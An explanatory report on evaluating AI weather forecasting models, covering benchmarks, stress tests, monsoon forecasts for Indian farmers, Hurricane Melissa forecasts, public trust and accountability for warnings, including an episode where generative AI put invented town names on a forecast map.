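Another experiment tests whether a model can use partial information. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) ran 60-day forecasts with four AI models and supplied perfect values of temperature, wind or pressure partway through. These quantities constrain one another in the atmosphere, so a model that has learned the links should correct the others when given one. The graph-based model performed worst, and in one setting it became unstable until the researchers changed which part of the atmosphere received the correction.

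The effect of changed analyses is easier to test because weather centres change them anyway, as ECMWF did in May 2026. In the live comparison that summer, WeatherNext 2 was the only one of the three AI models with no training data from the new IFS version, so part of any gap between it and the others could reflect that difference in training. A stress test would run each AI model across such a change without retraining, measure how much forecast skill it loses, and then measure how many months of new training data it takes to recover that skill.

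*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) tested AI models in colder and warmer climates by starting AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather every day from conditions in 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 degrees colder than 2023, and 2049 about 1.5 degrees warmer. In forecasts started from 1955, GraphCast and AIFS warmed the globe by 0.3 degrees in ten days, about a fifth of the difference between 1955 and 2023. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) summarises the results for 2049 as significant cold biases. The size of the error is less certain than its direction, because these were early versions of the models and the reference for 2049 is a climate simulation.

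*WIND* (2026) describes a possible remedy in which software holds the global average temperature and moisture at the warmer level during the forecast. With these averages held fixed, the AI model stayed in the warmer state over a 24-hour run. But someone has to supply the right averages, so the model hasn't learned by itself how a warmer atmosphere behaves.

### What the existing benchmarks leave out

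| Benchmark | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherBench 2 | Single forecasts and ensembles for 2020, on a 1.5-degree grid | Station observations, corrected physics-based forecasts, enough extreme events |
| Operational scorecards at ECMWF and NOAA | Live forecasts, with many standard scores | Independent scoring and most outside models |
| RealBench | The year 2025, operational analyses, over 10,000 stations, heat, cold and cyclones | Ensembles, and any purely physics-based model among its eight baselines |
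| Extreme Weather Bench | Five hazards from 2020 to 2024, with observations where possible and some marginal cases | Ensembles, floods, droughts and blizzards |
| *WP-MIP* | Physics-based, AI and hybrid models for 2024, with shared starting data and five reference analyses | Ensembles, live forecasts, more than one year |

Google Research's *Headline scorecards (2020)* compares operational models with ECMWF's analyses and all the others with ERA5, the same mixture that favoured HRES in the study of record temperatures. Rasp and colleagues did this because scoring the IFS against ERA5 would give it an error before the forecast had started. They also include a fairer baseline, forecasts that ECMWF made from ERA5 with the 2016 version of the IFS that produced ERA5. An AI model that starts from ERA5 can be compared fairly with these forecasts, but beating a 2016 model at 30-kilometre resolution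 is weak evidence that it could replace the current one.

The most useful next step would be a live trial of ensembles that uses *WP-MIP*'s shared starting data, RealBench's stations and Extreme Weather Bench's marginal cases. None of the benchmarks tests warnings, which depend on people as well as models.

### Who could run a neutral trial?

The WMO is the obvious host for a trial. It already coordinates *WP-MIP*, to which 11 institutions had contributed forecasts by July 2026, and some of its member countries have no global model that they would want to see win. *WP-MIP* also plans to have operational meteorologists judge rain forecasts without knowing which model made them. But most of its contributors are government centres that build physics-based models, and private companies have yet to take part. A trial without Google's models would leave out some of the strongest competitors.

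ECMWF also hosts AI Weather Quest, a public contest for forecasts several weeks ahead, and publishes the rules in *Evaluation System*. The ranking uses an early release of ERA5 for most quantities, and comparisons with other datasets don't affect it. If ECMWF hosted a trial of whether AI can replace physics-based forecasts, though, it would be judging its own systems, partly with its own data.

Companies can run good benchmarks, but their commercial interests make it sensible to divide the work. The WMO's verification specialists could write the rules, developers could submit forecasts, and a university group with no model in the contest could hold the archive and compute the scores. Publishing the archive afterwards would let anyone check the results.

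The trial would also need a first-rate physics-based system running throughout. If weather centres cut back their physics-based models early to save money, they would lose the baseline needed for a meaningful test.

### Is replacement the wrong comparison?

A hybrid may beat both kinds of model, as NOAA's combined ensemble did on most major measures. *WP-MIP* found different advantages in the Canadian and British hybrids, which nudge a physics-based model towards an AI forecast. They kept realistic small-scale variation and produced the full set of quantities that users need. Their errors were close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, but their RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 degrees higher than that of the AI models that guided them, apparently because of the small-scale variation.

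If the best system combines AI and physics, a comparison of only pure AI and pure physics would miss it. A weather centre would learn more by scoring the forecast with and without each part to measure how much that part adds. If the average temperature error is 1.50 degrees for the combined forecast and 1.52 for the AI forecast, the physics-based run reduces the error by 0.02 degrees. The centre might then use that run's computing power for something else, such as a larger AI ensemble or better data assimilation. But if the run catches one in ten of the floods the AI misses, the centre should probably keep it.

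The replacement tests are still useful despite this objection. A country that can't afford a global physics-based model needs to know how good an AI model is on its own, and everyone needs to know what would happen if the physics-based systems stopped. But for a centre such as ECMWF, the trial should also include a hybrid and a system that uses physics for data assimilation and AI for the rest of the forecast. Each should have the same total computing budget, since a hybrid that uses far more computing than either rival could win for that reason alone.

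## When can people rely on an AI forecast to make a decision?

People can rely on a forecast if it leads them to the choice they would have made had they known the true probabilities, which is a different standard from a low average error. Suppose a shopkeeper can spend 10 on sandbags to prevent flood damage of 100. Without sandbags, the expected loss is the probability of a flood times 100, so they are worth buying when

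$$p\times L>C,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a flood, $C$ the cost of protection and $L$ the loss it prevents. The shopkeeper's threshold is 10/100, or 10 percent.

Suppose an AI model gives a 5 percent chance of flooding on days when the true chance is 20 percent, so the shopkeeper doesn't buy sandbags. Over 100 such days, about 20 floods would cost the shopkeeper 2,000, while buying sandbags every day would have cost 1,000. The forecast would still look accurate, because the model gave a low chance and no flood came on about 80 of those days.

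An overall score can also hide the problem. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast says $f$, the expected Brier score is

$$(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

A forecast of 35 percent on those days is also off by 15 points, so it gets the same score as the forecast of 5 percent. But it leads the shopkeeper to buy sandbags, which is the right decision. For a neighbour whose sandbags cost 30, the right decision is to buy none, and the 5 percent forecast leads to it. The 35 percent forecast would lead the neighbour to spend 30 to avoid an expected loss of 20.

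Users therefore need to know whether a model's probabilities are accurate near their threshold for acting. The Albany group found that the ensemble from Google's cyclone model had too little spread. This fault is most misleading for people with low thresholds, who need to prepare for unlikely disasters.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million Indian farmers

The largest published use of AI forecasts for individual decisions was in India in 2025. Farmers there lose seed if they plant after early rain and a long dry spell follows. The national forecast of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip, correlates only weakly with when the rains start elsewhere. India's agriculture ministry therefore sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly local forecasts of the probability that lasting rains would begin in each of the coming weeks. The method comes from *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon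 forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026).

The messages gave probabilities because farmers have different thresholds for delaying planting. Suppose a farmer would lose 10 units of yield by waiting a week to plant and 40 if the planting failed. That farmer should wait if the chance of a false start to the rains exceeds 25 percent. A farmer who would lose only 20 units in a failed planting, because drought-tolerant seed would save half the crop, should wait only if the chance exceeds 50 percent. At a 30 percent chance, the first farmer should wait and the second should plant, so a message that said only "plant" or "wait" would be wrong for one of them.

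A forecast must also improve on what the farmer already knows. In one region around 18°N, the historical record gives only a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June, mainly because in most years it has already started by then. A farmer who can see that it hasn't started should expect a 42 percent chance. An AI forecast of 30 percent would beat the historical record but still leave the farmer worse informed.

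By this stricter test, the AI models weren't good enough on their own at lead times beyond a week. The raw probabilities from Google's NeuralGCM were overconfident. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes a benchmark of six models that helped Aitken and colleagues choose NeuralGCM and the AIFS. They combined rainfall forecasts from these two models with a statistical model built on 124 years of rain-gauge data. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combination's Brier score for the week ahead was about 15 percent better than that of the farmer's own expectation, and it kept some advantage out to four weeks.

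The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, on 24 May, then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. The blended forecast's Brier score was about 20 percent better than that of the historical record, a baseline Aitken and colleagues consider too easy. They report that the forecast also beat the harder baseline. Delivery was less successful, since lasting rains reached seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, each about 200 kilometres across, before any message went out.

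It is unclear how many farmers changed their plans. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) credits the programme with helping farmers adjust their planting, but there seems to be no published measurement of its effect. The evidence comes from earlier work:

- In a randomised trial in Telangana, farmers who had expected a shorter season than the forecast predicted planted more land and spent 34 percent more before harvest, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). That trial used a single seasonal forecast, not weekly AI-based ones.
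- A 2024 pilot sent forecasts to 9.45 million farmers. In phone surveys of a sample, 90 percent found them useful for planting decisions, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. PxD helped run the pilot, and calling a message useful is weaker evidence than acting on it.

Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should measure whether forecasts change decisions, rather than the harvest from a single season. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed because of a 30 percent chance of a dry spell will usually get good rain and a smaller crop than ordinary seed would have given. The choice may still have been right, just as a shopkeeper can be right to put out sandbags that go unused four times out of five.

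### What AI contributed to the forecasts for Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, tying the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives preliminary figures of 93 deaths across the Caribbean, 45 of them in Jamaica, and $8.8 billion in damage in Jamaica. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a discussion with each forecast, so anyone can trace how its forecasters used Google DeepMind's 50-member ensemble.

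| Date | Google's ensemble | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Average track heads north-east, and many members hit Hispaniola | Slow drift, then a turn west; Category 3 by day 5 |
| 23 October | Track shifts south-west; all 50 members reach at least Category 3 | Category 4, from a storm of 40 knots |
| 25 October | About 40 members reach Category 5 | Peak of 135 knots, just short of Category 5 |
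| 26 October | 48 members reach 140 knots | Peak of 140 knots, Category 5 |

The forecasters gave Google's model some weight but did not rely on it alone. On 22 October, they kept close to ECMWF's track but moved theirs slightly east "out of respect" for Google's model, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (2025). By the next day's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), Google's average had moved to the other side of the range of models. The forecasters shifted their track only slightly, blending Google's with the HCCA consensus.

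On 25 October, when four-fifths of Google's ensemble members showed Category 5, forecaster Philippe Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". His caution probably did little harm in Jamaica. In the same bulletin, he forecast the island's strongest direct landfall on record and told people to complete all preparations that day, so anyone who would have acted on a Category 5 forecast almost certainly had enough reason to act already.

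Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) gives the company's model more credit than the center's forecast discussions support. It reports that the model's confidence in a Category 5 landfall was 80 percent five days ahead and near 100 percent three days ahead. In the discussions, the 80 percent figure (about 40 of 50 ensemble members) appears three days before landfall, with a remark that earlier runs were similar, and 48 of 50 appears two days before. The five-day discussion gives only the share of members reaching Category 3. Google may have counted differently. Either way, 80 percent of members can be read as an 80 percent probability only if the ensemble is well calibrated.

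In the center's own verification, both the forecasters and the model did well. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the official five-day track error for Melissa averaged about 100 nautical miles, half the usual figure. The forecast made four days before landfall was off by 11 nautical miles. In Reinhart's slides, Google's track forecasts were as accurate as the official ones or slightly better. The official intensity forecasts beat every model's at lead times up to and including four days.

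The preview also overstates the center's warning by crediting it with almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 21* (2025), issued two days before landfall, forecast that Melissa would reach Category 5 offshore and weaken to the top of Category 4 by the time it hit Jamaica.

Over the 2025 Atlantic season, Google's model slightly beat the official track forecasts up to three days ahead, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The official intensity forecasts were better than the model's at 12 and 96 hours and about level otherwise, a less favorable result for the model than Local 10 reported. The forecasters also caught more cases of rapid intensification than any model did. They could see Google's forecasts before issuing their own, so these results don't show how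 well they would have done without the model.

Another AI system would have misled anyone who relied on it alone. Magnusson and Prates report in *Hurricane Melissa* that ECMWF's AIFS ensemble did not predict the storm's rapid strengthening and forecast its northward turn too early. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also forecast the turn too early, but some of its members predicted the strengthening. A forecaster who knew only that "the AI" had a good record on hurricanes would not have known which of the two AI systems to believe.

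### How forecasters and the public judge AI forecasts

Forecasters seem to judge AI models much as they judge other tools, by watching them work. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) summarises interviews with 29 US National Weather Service forecasters between 2021 and 2023. Some cared little about how developers had built a product and more about how well its forecasts turned out. Their trust grew in stages as they were introduced to a product, studied and questioned it outside live forecasting, and then watched it in real time. They worried that AI would miss rare events and that colleagues would rely on it in conditions it had not been trained on.

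People who compare forecasts directly can rank them differently from objective scores. In a 2024 US experiment, forecasters and researchers rated seven-day forecasts from three early AI models and the physics-based GFS. They ranked the GFS first on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast first on 4, and they favored the GFS more often than it had the best objective scores. McGovern suggests that they liked its realistic detail. That preference is sensible because blurring can mislead a forecaster about a storm's strength, but a sharp map can also show a storm in the wrong place.

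Before putting its AI model, AICON, into operation, the German weather service had its forecasters compare it with other models almost every day. *AICON* (2026) reports that they found it about as good as the physics-based ICON, including on rain, but noticed that its maps were smoother and that it tended to underpredict extremes. The service published no numbers from these comparisons, which it treated as a complement to the scores.

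Developers sometimes try to build trust with striking cases. Moldovan and colleagues show that the AIFS predicted record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS did. The case shows that the model can forecast snow far outside its training data. To apply the cost-loss rule, though, a user also needs to know how often the model predicts such snow when none falls, and one case can't show that.

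The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes a 2026 survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. About 80 percent said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, and about 40 percent said the same of AI forecasts. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports that 11 percent were "very confident" in AI forecasts, compared with 30 percent for established methods.

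These answers come mostly from people who had not knowingly used an AI forecast. About a fifth of respondents said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1 percent for physics-based ones, according to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls this "rational scepticism". Few people understand the equations behind physics-based forecasts either, so their confidence in those forecasts probably comes from decades of using them. Some may already use AI forecasts without realising it, since Google uses its AI model in the weather forecasts on its search page in areas that NOAA covers.

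People's trust in a warning also depends on who issues it. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China, who trusted government warnings more than AI ones. Agreement between the two increased their trust and their intention to protect themselves. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe one. That is often sensible when precautions cost little, but it could also lead people to act on a chatbot's false alarm instead of a correct official forecast. The warnings were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when a real evacuation would cost them a week's income.

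### Invented towns on a weather map

Even a good forecast can reach the public with mistakes that its accuracy scores don't measure. In January 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, that included two places that don't exist. It gave "Orangeotild" a 10 percent chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, outside the area of stronger gusts. Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’*, in the Washington Post, reported that the agency confirmed the errors came from generative AI.

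The agency said the office had used AI to make the base map for the forecast. It corrected the map, and deleted the original post on the day the newspaper asked about it, according to beSpacific's *‘Whata Bod’*, which reprints part of the article. Nothing in that account suggests the wind probabilities were wrong. But residents who don't recognise the place names can't tell which probability applies to their home, so they can't use the forecast to make a decision.

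Errors in presenting a forecast are easier to prevent than errors in the forecast itself, because the right answer is known before publication. Ordinary mapping software can take town names from an official list, and a program can check every number against the forecast file. To catch omissions, the video model's main fault in the Shipping Forecast experiment, a program could confirm that every gale in the forecast data appears in the bulletin. The AI-written forecast discussions in *AFDBench* are harder to check because they explain why the weather will develop as it does, and an explanation can be wrong even when all its numbers are right.

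A weather office has staff who can run these checks. But someone who asks a chatbot for a storm graphic, as the Alabama county official did after Hurricane Isaias, usually has neither the forecast file nor the training to spot the mistake.

### Who answers for a wrong warning?

So far, people have relied on the public body that issues the forecast. Google DeepMind says that in its work with weather agencies, only the national meteorological authorities issue official warnings, and it tells readers to consult them. ECMWF supplies its output to national weather services, which issue the warnings for their own countries. The National Hurricane Center publishes its official forecast under its own name, and each forecast discussion ends with the name of the forecaster who wrote it. During Hurricane Melissa, it passed its forecasts to Jamaica's meteorological service, and local officials organised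 the evacuations.

The US National Weather Service has looser rules for AI in its public communications. It told the Washington Post that staff don't commonly use AI for this, but that the agency doesn't prohibit it. It accepted responsibility for the Idaho map. None of these statements covers legal liability, such as whether Google would owe anything if a fault in its model led an agency to call off an evacuation.

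Responsibility for a forecast is only meaningful if the people responsible can overrule the model and work without it. The Hurricane Center could do both in 2025. Papin discounted Google's Category 5 forecasts for a time, and when some AI models did not arrive in time for the forecast, the center still had its physics-based ones. A small weather service that could afford only a free AI forecast would be just as responsible for its warnings but would have much less to check them against.

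When someone reads an AI forecast on a search page, no forecaster has reviewed it for that person's situation, and the only safeguard is the advice to check the official forecast. Responsibility was clearer in the Indian programme, where the ministry answered for the probabilities and the farmers, who knew their own land and savings, made the decision.

### Can people trust a forecast that nobody can explain?

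One argument for trusting an unexplained forecast is that the cost-loss rule needs only a probability from it. If floods occur about 20 percent of the time when a model forecasts a 20 percent chance, the shopkeeper can act on its forecasts without knowing how it works. Forecasters already do something similar. The HCCA consensus weights its component models by their past performance, not by a physical argument about the storm. Papin also gave weight to the AI tracks for Melissa because they had been the best that season.

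Wang and Qin (2026) argue in *From speed to trust* that AI-based warnings need transparency as well as accuracy. The strongest reason for this is that a model's accuracy record covers only past conditions, and the model may do worse in different ones. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather well but failed on Category 5 storms. The first operational AIFS lost accuracy when its starting data changed, although the model stayed the same.

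The Melissa discussions contain examples for and against relying on an AI forecast that has no physical explanation. On 22 October, the physics-based GFS forecast a sharp turn to the north-east. Papin had a reason to discount it, because the run showed a more upright storm than the other models did, and an aircraft had just found the real one tilted. Google's model forecast a similar turn with no reason he could check, and he shifted his track slightly towards it because of its record. The turn didn't happen. A day later, Google's track jumped south-west, again without explanation, while the HAFS models moved north-east for a physical reason that Papin could name. Google's forecast was closer to what happened, since Melissa kept moving west before it turned north into Jamaica.

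A model's track record shows how often its forecasts are right, and an explanation of a forecast can help a forecaster notice when it is wrong. Users need the explanation more when the record is a poor match for their decision. A farmer deciding each week whether to plant can use the record of similar forecasts for the same region and lead time over many seasons. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a storm stronger than any on record has no such record, so a physics-based forecast is most useful in that case because a meteorologist can examine the physical reasoning behind it.
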